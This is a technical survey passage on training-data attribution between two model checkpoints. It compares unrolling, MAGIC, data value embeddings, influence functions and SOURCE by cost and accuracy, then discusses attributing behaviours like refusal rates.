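At any point in this pass, u is the slope of the *final* query loss with respect to the parameters at that point in the window. In the toy model, u is −0.5 at B's step and −0.25 at A's. TracIn multiplies the same example gradients by the slope of the query loss at that step, which is −1 for B and −2 for A. Replacing TracIn's slope with u, the only difference between the two formulas, turns an estimate of an example's share into an estimate of the effect of removing it.

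The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, which is impossible to store. But the pass needs only the product Hₜu, which is the gradient of the dot product between ḡₜ and a fixed u. Computing this product takes a small multiple of the time needed for an ordinary gradient, so the whole pass takes time of the same order as training.

Memory is the harder problem, because the pass needs the parameters at every step. A billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers take up 4 gigabytes, or 12 with Adam's two running averages. Storing all of these for a window of 1,000 steps takes 12 terabytes.

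### Rebuilding the states instead of storing them

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that needs far less storage. They treat a training run as one long computation whose inputs include the choices made beforehand, and call the gradient of the outcome with respect to such a choice a *metagradient*. To attribute a behaviour to data, one gives every training example a weight (1 if it is used normally, 0 if it is left out) and differentiates the behaviour measure with respect to the weights. For plain SGD, this is the calculation above with the sign reversed, because removing an example lowers its weight. The method also works for Adam, since the state at each step can include Adam's running averages as well as the parameters. The derivative then includes an example's effect on later steps through momentum, which TracIn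 and LESS omit.

To differentiate through a whole training run, standard software would have to store the intermediate results of every operation. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that even a toy digit classifier would need terabytes. Going back one step at a time requires storing only the state at each step, but in the example that still takes 12 terabytes. Their algorithm, *REPLAY*, saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

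Suppose the window has 1,000 steps. REPLAY runs through it and saves every hundredth state. It then returns to the last of these, repeats the final hundred steps and saves every tenth state, then repeats the last ten steps and saves every state. It differentiates back through those ten steps, deletes their states and rebuilds the ten before them. If each level splits a stretch into k parts, the memory grows as k logₖ T for T steps, and the method runs the training 1 + logₖ T times. With k = 10, that is roughly 30 saved states, or 360 gigabytes, and four runs of the window. Every repetition has to reproduce the same states, so the order of the data and all other randomness must be fixed. If the hardware makes a replay differ from the original run, as Nadkarni and colleagues saw with OLMo 2, the scores apply to the replay and only approximately to the original run.

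Even an exact derivative can be useless if the outcome changes so erratically with the weights that the slope at one point is a poor guide to the outcome nearby. Engstrom and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied REPLAY to standard training routines. The metagradients were often infinite, and generally unhelpful for optimization. They call a routine *metasmooth* if the slope changes only gradually. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, they found that wider layers, smaller final outputs and a different placement of the normalization layers made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom also add a small constant under the square root in Adam's update, because otherwise the derivative of 1/√v becomes enormous for any parameter whose past gradients were close to zero.

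These are changes to the training recipe, so they come too late for someone who already has the two checkpoints. That person can either hope that the original recipe was smooth enough, or rerun the window with a smoother one and confirm that the behaviour still changes. Starting the window from a trained model helps, because Ilyas and Engstrom report that a few hundred steps of prior training are usually enough to induce smoothness.

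### How well MAGIC predicts reruns

*MAGIC* applies REPLAY to the weights of the training examples. Ilyas and Engstrom first tested it on a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They removed random sets of 1 per cent of the images, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the predicted and actual losses on 50 test images. The average LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the better of two established methods, TRAK and EK-FAC.

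In their largest test, Ilyas and Engstrom used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on the instruction data from LESS. The queries were 32 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 1 per cent of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

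Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test in a setting closer to the two-checkpoint case. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model with 92 million parameters for 256 steps on 2,048 chunks of children's stories. Over 500 queries, MAGIC's LDS was 0.995 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.996 with 5 per cent removed. For a ResNet-9 trained from scratch, it was 0.91 and 0.78 with the same fractions removed. The fine-tuning used a learning rate less than a hundredth of the one in pretraining, so the parameters probably moved very little, which makes a straight-line approximation more accurate. However, short fine-tuning at a low learning rate is common in practice, and for that case these results are close to the best possible.

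Ilyas and Engstrom found that the LDS fell as the fraction of training data removed rose to 20 per cent, which they attribute to curvature. The slope with all weights at 1 predicts the outcome less accurately as more weights are set to 0.

All of these tests remove random sets. There is some evidence that metagradients also find the changes to the data that matter most. Engstrom and colleagues used them to corrupt a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training set in order to lower the model's accuracy as much as possible. Accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent, whereas the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91. They also used metagradients to select instruction data for Gemma-2B. The model trained on that selection scored 36.7 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 35.2 after training on either all the data or a selection by LESS. But both procedures recompute the metagradient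 after each round of changes, so these results don't show how reliable a single set of scores is.

### One run or the average of many

Part of MAGIC's lead over TRAK and EK-FAC may come from how the methods were tested. The reruns all used the same starting parameters and data order, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average over many runs in which these vary.

The toy model with unequal steps shows how different the two targets are. If A comes before B, the removal effects are 0.84 for A and 0.22 for B, and reversing the order swaps them. Averaged over random orders, both effects are 0.53, so a perfect prediction of the average would give the two examples the same score, even though A's effect was almost four times as large in the run that took place.

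Ilyas and Engstrom point out that perfect predictions for many individual runs give a perfect prediction of the average, but that the average does not reveal what happened in any one run. Predicting the average this way takes one set of backward passes per run. The single-run effect is the one that matters for two given checkpoints, but it does not reliably predict what cleaning the data will do in a fresh run. If someone deleted A expecting an effect of 0.84, the actual effect would be smaller if the next shuffle had put A second.

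### Many queries at once

For one CIFAR-10 query, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor. In general, it takes three to five times as much computation as the training it explains. TRAK and EK-FAC were both 20 to 100 times slower on a single CIFAR-10 query, but most of their work can be reused for other queries, while MAGIC has to repeat its backward pass for each one. One pass can still be enough to study a single change in behaviour. If the behaviour is measured as an average over 200 prompts, one pass covers all of them, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Scoring each prompt separately would take 200 passes.

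Wang and colleagues avoid the repeated passes by attaching the factors to the example instead of the query. Their *data value embedding* e(z) of an example z, used at step s, is δₙ, the estimated shift in the later checkpoint's parameters if z is left out. It doesn't depend on the query, so once the embeddings exist, scoring a new query takes one gradient and one dot product per example. To compute them, Wang and colleagues approximate each Hessian by a sum of products of the batch's own gradients, a form of the *generalized Gauss–Newton* approximation. The embeddings then follow from a recurrence that starts at the last step and works backwards:

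e(z) = ηₛ∇ℓ(θₛ, z) − ηₛ Σ [ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(θₛ, z) ] e(z′), summed over all examples z′ used at later steps t

The batch gradient here is a sum, not an average. The first term is what z contributed at its own step. The second subtracts what the model would have learned anyway from similar later examples. For instance, the embedding of an early document about quantum computing shrinks if many later documents cover the same subject, because their gradients overlap with its gradient. If few do, the document keeps most of its effect.

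In the toy model, e(B) = 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 and e(A) = −1 − 0.5 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.5. These shifts are correct partly by luck, because the approximation uses the squared gradient at B's step as the curvature, and both happen to be 1. At w = 1.5, the squared gradient would be 0.25 and the curvature still 1. The approximation is better justified for cross-entropy, the usual loss of language models. The approximation also rules out downward curvature, so with small steps an embedding can represent effects that fade over training but not effects that grow.

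Storage is again an obstacle, because every embedding has as many entries as the model has parameters, and the recurrence needs the gradient of every example at the step that used it. Wang and colleagues therefore compress the gradients. They applied the method to a 410-million-parameter language model that they trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, a large collection of public text.

Chen and colleagues keep MAGIC's exact backward pass but run it fewer times. A pass that starts from a mixture of query gradients returns the same mixture of the queries' scores, so they can estimate every query's scores from a limited number of mixtures. Each mixture also requires a pass that carries derivatives forwards through training, to work out how strongly each query's scores resemble the measured ones. They offer two ways to choose the mixtures. *MAGE* is designed to recover the largest scores as exactly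 as possible, and *SPELL* gives every query equal importance.

For 500 queries, the average LDS was as follows, with 1 per cent of the data removed:

| Model | SPELL, 50 mixtures | SPELL, 100 mixtures | MAGIC, 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 92M language model on stories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

SPELL keeps about half of the accuracy with a fifth of the passes. That is better than the alternatives Chen and colleagues tried with the same number of passes, but someone with a few important prompts would do better to compute the effects on those prompts exactly. MAGE can be the better choice if the queries differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the data. With 500 mixtures for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it matched MAGIC on the most sensitive quarter of the images, with an LDS of 0.92, but reached only 0.35 on the least sensitive quarter. The length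 of a query's gradient at the later checkpoint predicts almost perfectly which group the query will fall into, so one can check its sensitivity before running any passes.

### Removing groups of related examples

All these methods predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members. For A and B, this gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but removing both raises the loss by 1.875. The high LDS values don't rule out such errors, because a random set rarely contains many near copies of the same example. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) raises this objection and adds that no amount of extra computation can fix the error, because it comes from assuming that effects add up.

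Gunn instead keeps the higher-order terms, which describe how examples interact. In the toy model, they close the gap completely. The estimate for removing both examples is 0.5 with first-order terms alone, and rises to 1.25, 1.75 and 1.875 as the second-, third- and fourth-order terms are added. The difficulty is that there are so many terms. For 270,000 examples, the second-order terms alone include one for each of about 36 billion pairs.

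The scheme perturbs the weights of all the examples at once in a random direction. It trains with short polynomials in place of ordinary numbers, where the variable is the size of the perturbation. The final coefficients are random mixtures of the terms of each order, so the scheme never computes the individual terms. By combining many such runs, one can estimate the effect of removing any small set of examples, even for a query that was not known during training.

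Reducing the error to ε increases the training time, the storage and the compute for each prediction by a factor of about 1/ε². Leaving aside constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 in the behaviour measure would take as much compute as 100 training runs. The guarantee also depends on *stability*, the assumption that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Gunn checked this only in a minimal set of experiments with microgpt, a very small language model. For now, removing a group of related examples and rerunning the window is a more practical way to find out what the group did.

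### What is feasible at present

The costs compare as follows for a window of T steps:

| Method | Storage | Computation | Each further query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out reruns | the earlier checkpoint and the altered models | up to one rerun of the window per example | one evaluation per altered model |
| Backward pass with all states saved | T states | a small multiple of training | another pass |
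| REPLAY and MAGIC | about k logₖ T states | 3 to 5 times training | another 3 to 5 times training |
| Data value embeddings | compressed gradients and embeddings for all examples | a gradient per example at each step, then the recurrence | one dot product per example |
| Gunn's sketch | about 1/ε² models | about 1/ε² times training | about 1/ε² evaluations of the query |

"Training" here means only the window between the two checkpoints. If that window is a short fine-tuning run, even five times its compute may be very small compared with the compute used in pretraining.

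Open-source libraries have made some of this routine. Bergson includes an implementation of MAGIC. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present another library, which includes data value embeddings and *AdamW-influence*, a version of unrolling by Deng and colleagues that accounts for AdamW's running averages and weight decay. They compared the two libraries on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, over a window of 16 steps. They replayed the window 50 times, each time leaving out a different training text, and measured the change in loss on 64 queries. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.845 for AdamW-influence and 0.833 for Bergson's MAGIC, and AdamW-influence took less time. The difference in correlation is small, and Liu and colleagues were testing their own library against a rival. Both correlations are well below MAGIC's LDS values, but this test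 is different and in one respect harder, because it ranks single examples. Their effects are so small that Liu and colleagues had to switch off dropout, a source of randomness in training, to measure them.

They ran the same test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and on OLMo-3-7B, using one B200 graphics processor, 256 gigabytes of main memory and a terabyte of disk. To save memory and time, AdamW-influence can use a random selection of the gradient's entries in each layer. On all three models, scores from 8,192 entries per layer agreed with the reruns better than scores from 512, but took two to three times as long to compute. A single processor can therefore unroll a short window of a 7-billion-parameter model's training, at least with a random selection of entries. The library's headline figure of 110 billion parameters applies to gradient dot products and influence functions, which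 do not follow an example's effect through the later steps.

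## When can influence functions be used between checkpoints?

Influence functions need only one checkpoint, whereas unrolling needs the parameters at every step of the window, or a way to rebuild them. Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. The method compares the parameters that minimise the loss on all the data with those that minimise it without the example z, rather than comparing two training runs. The calculation doesn't use the path that the optimizer took. This reduces the computation required, but makes the method hard to apply to a window, because both checkpoints usually lie partway along that path.

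### The formula and its assumptions

Suppose that training has reached θ*, the minimum of the average loss over N examples. The examples' gradients cancel there. Without z they no longer cancel, so the minimum moves. If the loss is close to quadratic around θ*, with Hessian H, it moves by about

(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z)

Multiplying this by the slope of the behaviour measure f gives the estimated removal effect:

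IF(z) = (1/N) ∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z)

An influence function takes the dot product of two gradients with the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, between them. H⁻¹ divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature λ, because the minimum moves further where the loss is flatter.

The formula is accurate under the right conditions. For example, if a training set has 99 copies of A, whose loss is ½(w − 2)², and one copy of C, whose loss is ½(w + 2)², the average loss is lowest at w = 1.96. At that point, C's gradient is 3.96 and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing C will raise w by 3.96/100 = 0.0396, and the true rise is 0.04.

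The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it and that the Hessian H is invertible. None of these assumptions can be relied on at an intermediate checkpoint.

Convergence is the easiest assumption to check. In the window of A and then B, training stops at w = 1.5, but the minimum is at w = 2. Both gradients are zero at the minimum, so the formula gives each example a removal effect of zero. That is correct for training to convergence, since B alone would eventually bring w to 2, but in the actual run, removing either example raises the query's loss by 0.375. In practice, people use the gradients from the checkpoint they have. At w = 1.5, the formula then gives ½ × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.125 for each example, a third of the true effect. The derivation does not justify this number, because the gradients at w = 1.5 do not sum to zero.

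A large network's loss also has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started. On a quadratic loss, for example, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest to its starting point. A window starts at the earlier checkpoint, which does not appear in the influence function formula.

The formula divides the gradient by the Hessian's curvature in each direction, so a direction with no curvature makes it divide by zero. Negative curvature is worse, because it reverses the sign. At a curvature of −0.01, the formula multiplies the gradient by −100, which turns a proponent into an opponent. *Steering by Influence* (2026) concludes that the formula is undefined for typical networks, whose Hessian at the end of training is singular or has both positive and negative curvature.

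Like TracInCP at a single checkpoint, the formula also ignores the order of the data. When B's step is half the size of A's, it gives both examples 0.28, but their true removal effects are 0.84 and 0.22. The problem is worse when training has several stages. Attributing a model's behaviour after SFT and DPO would require pooling the data from both stages and assuming that the final model minimises the loss on all of it, even though DPO may have undone part of the effect of SFT.

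### What damped influence functions estimate

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice. Researchers usually replace H with G + cI. G is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. G never has negative curvature when the loss is cross-entropy. The *damping* c is a small positive constant that raises the curvature in every direction, so the formula divides by λ + c, which is never zero.

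Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what this modified formula estimates. They named it the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. If θₙ is the model at hand, the PBRF is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ D(θ, θₙ) − (1/N) ℓ(θ, z) + (c/2) |θ − θₙ|²

The sum runs over the training examples, and D is a *Bregman divergence*, which measures how far the outputs of θ differ from those of θₙ. For cross-entropy, minimising D is equivalent to training on the same inputs with the model's own predictions as labels. The middle term favours a higher loss on z. The last term penalises any movement of the parameters, which gives damping a meaning here too. The PBRF therefore describes the later checkpoint after a small edit that makes it worse on z while changing its other predictions and its parameters as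 little as possible.

The toy model shows why the PBRF replaces the labels with predictions. Suppose we measure A's effect by continuing to train from w = 1.5 on B without A. This raises w to 2, but removing A should lower w, because A had pushed it upwards. The rise is due to the extra training. In the PBRF, the target for each example is the current prediction of 1.5, so extra training alone doesn't change w. Only the term for A moves w, and w falls.

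Bae, Ng and colleagues compared influence estimates with three kinds of measured effect. They trained several networks on a tenth of MNIST, removed 20 random training examples one at a time, and recorded the change in test loss. The correlations with the influence estimates were:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Further training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
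| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each figure is rough because it is based on only 20 removals, but the last column clearly differs from the other two. Most of the mismatch with retraining came from the starting point, the damping and the lack of convergence. The linear approximation and the matrix inversion caused much smaller errors. Lack of convergence was the largest source of mismatch for a two-layer language model trained for ten epochs. We should expect the same source of mismatch in a window that ends in the middle of training.

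Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They prefer it to retraining when a model has not converged, because they consider the effect of training for longer a nuisance. The reason for that preference does not apply to windows, since a rerun of the window takes the same number of steps as the original and there is no extra training to exclude. A text also gets the same gradient, and thus the same rank, whether the model saw it during the window, a year earlier or never. A high score shows that editing the text out of the later checkpoint would affect the behaviour, but not that the text produced the change. It is still a reason to look for the text in the training log.

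However, the poor match with retraining may make influence functions look worse than they are. In later experiments, Bae, Lin and colleagues found that every method's LDS dropped sharply when they removed only one example, because the randomness of training can hide such a small effect. Influence functions score better when the test removes groups of examples.

### Making the inverse affordable

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the matching block of G has about 280 trillion entries, which makes it too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang used an iterative method, which can take thousands of iterations per query. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models with billions of parameters. To do this, they used *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature),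 an approximation that other researchers had developed for optimization.

EK-FAC treats each layer separately. For one input, the gradient with respect to a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. G is an average over products of such gradients. EK-FAC computes one average for the layer inputs and another for the output gradients, then combines them as if the inputs and output gradients were statistically independent. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, this replaces the huge block with two matrices the size of the layer. Their eigenvectors give a set of directions for the layer's weights, and EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each direction from the data. To apply the damped inverse, it rotates the gradient into those directions, divides each entry by its curvature plus c, and rotates the result back.

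The same matrices work for every query, so a new query needs only one such calculation. Searching for its most influential examples still takes a lot of computation, because each candidate needs its own gradient. Grosse and colleagues restricted the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers, and filtering for words shared with the query can shorten the list of candidates.

The approximation loses accuracy because real layers influence each other and their inputs are not independent of their output gradients. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, reduce this error with a solver called *ASTRA*. It starts from the EK-FAC solution and multiplies it by the actual G + cI, estimated from a batch of data. If the solution were exact, the product would equal the query's gradient. ASTRA passes the difference between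 the two through the EK-FAC inverse, uses the result to correct the solution, and repeats. In their experiments it usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

In many settings, influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5. Averaging the scores from several independently trained models often raised this to 0.6. The gain was largest for a convolutional image classifier, where the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also found that restricting the solution to directions of high curvature made the scores clearly worse. Stopping a plain iterative solver early has a similar effect, because it acts as extra damping and suppresses the flat directions. Some of influence functions' bad reputation may be due to solvers that stopped too soon.

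However, a better solver does not change what the formula estimates, and these tests used the version of the LDS that averages over retrainings, not the single-run version. Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse by sampling parameters near a checkpoint, but they also describe only that checkpoint, not the training that led to it.

### SOURCE puts the length of training back in

In 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues used unrolling to derive a formula that resembles an influence function. Their method, *SOURCE*, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the learning rate, the average curvature and each example's average gradient stay constant within each. These assumptions reduce the many factors that unrolling multiplies step by step to a short expression.

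Consider a single direction with curvature λ, and a segment of K steps at learning rate η. Let g be the average gradient of z in that direction. As in unrolling, leaving z out of a step shifts the parameters by ηg/b, and each later step multiplies the shift by (1 − ηλ). SOURCE averages over all the ways of drawing the batches, so z has the same chance, b/N, of filling any given place in training. The expected shift at the end of the segment is

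(1/N) ηg [1 + (1 − ηλ) + … + (1 − ηλ)ᴷ⁻¹]

This is a geometric series. Its sum is close to

(1/N) g × (1 − exp(−ηKλ)) / λ

Each later segment has its own η, K and λ, and multiplies the shift by exp(−ηKλ), the fraction of the shift that remains after that segment. The dot product of the final shift with the query's gradient at the later checkpoint gives the removal effect.

The whole difference from TracIn and from influence functions lies in the factor (1 − exp(−ηKλ))/λ. With no curvature, each of the K steps would contribute η, so the factor would be ηK in every direction, as in a gradient dot product. At convergence it would be 1/λ. For a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, ηK is 10:

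| Curvature λ | SOURCE | No curvature (ηK) | Influence function (1/λ) | Damped, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.90 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 10 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |

In a flat direction, 100 steps are too few for training to get near the minimum, so an example's effect is the sum of the updates it contributed. The undamped influence function overstates this effect by a factor of ten or a hundred. In a steep direction, training converges within the segment, so the influence function is accurate and the gradient dot product is a hundred times too large.

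The last column shows why damping often helps. With c = 1/(ηK), a damped influence function follows SOURCE closely at both ends of the range and is off by about a fifth in the middle. Damping therefore accounts for the limited length of training, and its size can be calculated from the training log instead of found by trial and error. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used the damping values that SOURCE implies, averaged over three segments. These were 0.0052 for a 20-epoch run on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and 0.10 for a 3-epoch run on a noisy version of it.

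For windows trained with SGD, gradient dot products are therefore enough in directions where the curvature is far below 1/(ηK), because the inverse Hessian adds almost nothing there. Where the curvature is far above 1/(ηK), training has settled and influence functions apply. A window of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 has 1/(ηK) = 10, so influence functions apply only in directions with very high curvature. With momentum of 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the parameters ten times as far, so η should be multiplied by ten. For Adam, SOURCE has a version of the formula that includes the optimizer's rescaling.

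In the toy model, we can treat A and B as one segment with ηK = 1. Their average gradient over the two steps is −1.5, so the estimate for each is ½ × 0.63 × (−1.5) × (−0.5) = 0.24. This is close to the 0.25 from unrolling and nearly twice the 0.125 from the influence function at the same checkpoint. It falls short of the true 0.375 for the same reason that unrolling does.

SOURCE still doesn't account for the order of steps within a segment. If B's step is half the size, using a single segment gives an estimate of 0.30 for both examples. With a separate segment for each step, the estimates are 0.46 for A and 0.17 for B, compared with 0.56 and 0.19 from unrolling. Using more segments therefore captures some of the effect of order, but takes more computation.

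The averaging matters most in pretraining, where each document usually appears once. At λ = 1 in the table, SOURCE gives every document in the segment a factor of 1.0. In the actual run, the factor would be about 10 for a document in the final batch, 0.07 for one halfway through and 0.0005 for one at the start. The average of 1.0 is correct for a randomly shuffled run, but hardly any document in this run has a factor close to it.

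### Tests on unfinished and two-stage training

In their experiments, Bae, Lin and colleagues generally used six saved checkpoints and three equal segments. SOURCE can be used without a record of which batch each example was in, as long as it is known which segment's data the example belonged to. It takes as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function at each checkpoint, or only one per segment in a version that averages the parameters first.

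On FashionMNIST, SOURCE had an LDS of 0.46, its faster version 0.42, influence functions 0.30 and TracIn 0.20. The models were trained for 20 epochs, and LDS was measured by retraining on random halves of the data. Averaging over ten trained models raised SOURCE to 0.53 and influence functions to 0.45. Influence functions were at a disadvantage because they used a damping of only 0.00000001, so SOURCE's lead may come partly from having suitable damping built in. Influence functions computed at the later checkpoint with more damping would be a stricter baseline.

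To test models that had not converged, Bae, Lin and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the targets in FashionMNIST and in a dataset on concrete strength, and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions usually predict reruns better than TracIn, but here they did worse. SOURCE did better than both. We would expect this from the table, because many directions are still far from settled after three epochs.

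A lack of convergence is enough on its own to make influence functions less accurate. Bae, Lin and colleagues ran an experiment on linear and logistic regression, which have none of the complications of neural networks. After three epochs, SOURCE with a single segment still had a higher LDS than influence functions, though the gap narrowed as training went on. When they computed the exact minimum instead of training towards it, influence functions predicted the effect of removing training examples very well, even when only one was removed.

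The two-stage tests come closer to a fine-tuning pipeline. In one, a network was trained for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, a pretrained ResNet-50 was trained for 30 epochs on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then for 10 on art paintings. The task was to predict how removing first-stage data would affect queries from the second stage. SOURCE used one segment per stage, while influence functions had to pool the two datasets. SOURCE again had the highest LDS. In these and the unconverged tests, its scores from a single trained model typically beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten models.

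Bae, Lin and colleagues also removed the top-scored proponents of 100 correctly classified test examples and retrained the model. The retrained model misclassified more of these test examples when SOURCE had chosen the proponents than when the other methods had. The difference was larger for the rotated digits than in ordinary training.

These results favour SOURCE over influence functions when training stopped early or switched to different data, but the two-stage tests measure attribution to data from *before* the final stage. Someone comparing the checkpoints before and after a fine-tuning run usually wants to know about the final stage. SOURCE uses only the last segment for this. Attribution should be easier in that case because no later training alters the effect, but these tests did not measure it separately.

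It is also uncertain how well SOURCE works on larger models. The largest model in the tests was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Bae, Lin and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large language model pretrains, which would make it inaccurate to treat them as constant within a few segments of training. In practice, SOURCE also relies on EK-FAC, so, like data value embeddings, it cannot represent an effect that grows through later steps. Researchers have since applied EK-FAC influence functions to much larger models, including to the post-training of OLMo 3.

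## How is a behaviour, rather than the loss on one text, attributed?

Gradient dot products, unrolling and influence functions all start from the gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to the parameters. The loss on a text has such a gradient, but a refusal rate usually comes from sampling a hundred or so answers and counting those that a judge (often another language model) labels as refusals. A count changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient.

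The expected rate, over every answer the model might give, does change smoothly. Its gradient is

∇rate = average over sampled answers of [ verdict × ∇ log p(answer) ]

where the verdict is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. However, this estimate is noisy, and it is zero if none of the sampled answers shows the behaviour. That is the normal situation at the earlier checkpoint when the behaviour is new. Attribution methods therefore usually work with a smoother substitute for the rate, and the ranking of examples depends on the substitute.

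### Loss, accuracy and the gap between two answers

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with either Warsaw or Kraków, and we save a checkpoint every 100 steps. The numbers are invented:

| Step | log p(Warsaw) | log p(Kraków) | Gap | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 | −4.2 | −0.8 | Kraków |
| 100 | −3.6 | −3.0 | −0.6 | Kraków |
| 200 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −0.2 | Kraków |
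| 300 | −1.8 | −2.1 | 0.3 | Warsaw |
| 400 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 | Warsaw |

The simplest substitute is the loss on a fixed answer, here −log p(Warsaw). It falls smoothly from 5.0 to 1.2, with more than a third of the fall in the first 100 steps. But Kraków also becomes much more likely in those steps, because the model is mostly learning that a Polish city comes next. TracIn applied to this loss would give high scores to texts that teach the model to expect a Polish city, even if they don't mention which city is the capital.

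Accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 between steps 200 and 300 because the gap happens to cross zero there. The examples in those steps moved the gap by 0.5, but the next hundred steps moved it by just as much and the previous hundred by 0.4. Searching only steps 200 to 300 for the cause would miss more than two thirds of the movement. A sudden jump in accuracy is therefore not evidence that a few examples caused it.

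The gap itself avoids both problems. It moves smoothly, and accuracy changes exactly where it crosses zero. For any prompt that the two checkpoints answer differently, the same measure is

f(θ) = log p(new answer) − log p(old answer)

where the new answer comes from the later checkpoint and the old one from the earlier.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use a similar comparison to define learning. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction or fact. They count the construction or fact as learned from those sentences if only the model trained on them gives the correct test sentence a higher log-probability than every incorrect variant. To find the examples responsible, they subtract each example's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. For "The boy hurt himself"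 and "The boy hurt herself", the subtraction removes most of the influence of the shared words.

For dot products and influence functions, subtracting the scores is the same as attributing the gap, because both methods' scores are linear in the query's gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues normalise their scores, so the two are not exactly the same. They found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact itself.

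Real answers rarely differ by only one word. If the new answer is a one-line refusal and the old one is a 300-word essay, the gap between their log-probabilities also reflects length, tone and subject, and the essay dominates it because it has many more tokens. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length corrects for this, but the answer with the higher score may then not be the more probable one. The gap can also widen while the new answer becomes *less* likely, as long as the old answer's probability falls faster. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on relative probabilities. It helps to check each log-probability separately, and how often the behaviour appears in sampled answers, before attributing a change in the gap.

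### Single-query bias

Any measure based on one answer partly reflects that answer's words. Most of the tokens in a harmful answer are about its subject, and each contributes to the query's gradient. A training text with the same words or layout therefore has a similar gradient and ranks highly, even if it contains nothing harmful. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) cites Grosse and colleagues' finding that shared tokens were the best indicator of high influence in small models, while more abstract similarities mattered in larger ones. Its own method also gave the highest scores to texts that shared many tokens with the query.

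Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give an example from a model they fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by topic and ranked the groups by influence on this answer. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest.

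The usual remedy is to average the measure over many prompts. If 200 prompts on different subjects all lead to refusals, the subjects mostly average out and what the refusals share remains. That includes wording, so if every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", the top examples may be texts with apologies. An average can also hide changes that cancel, for example if the model now refuses more questions about weapons and fewer about medicine. Adding a few similar queries may not help much. Kowal and colleagues saw little difference between using the single answer that showed a trait most strongly and averaging over the top five.

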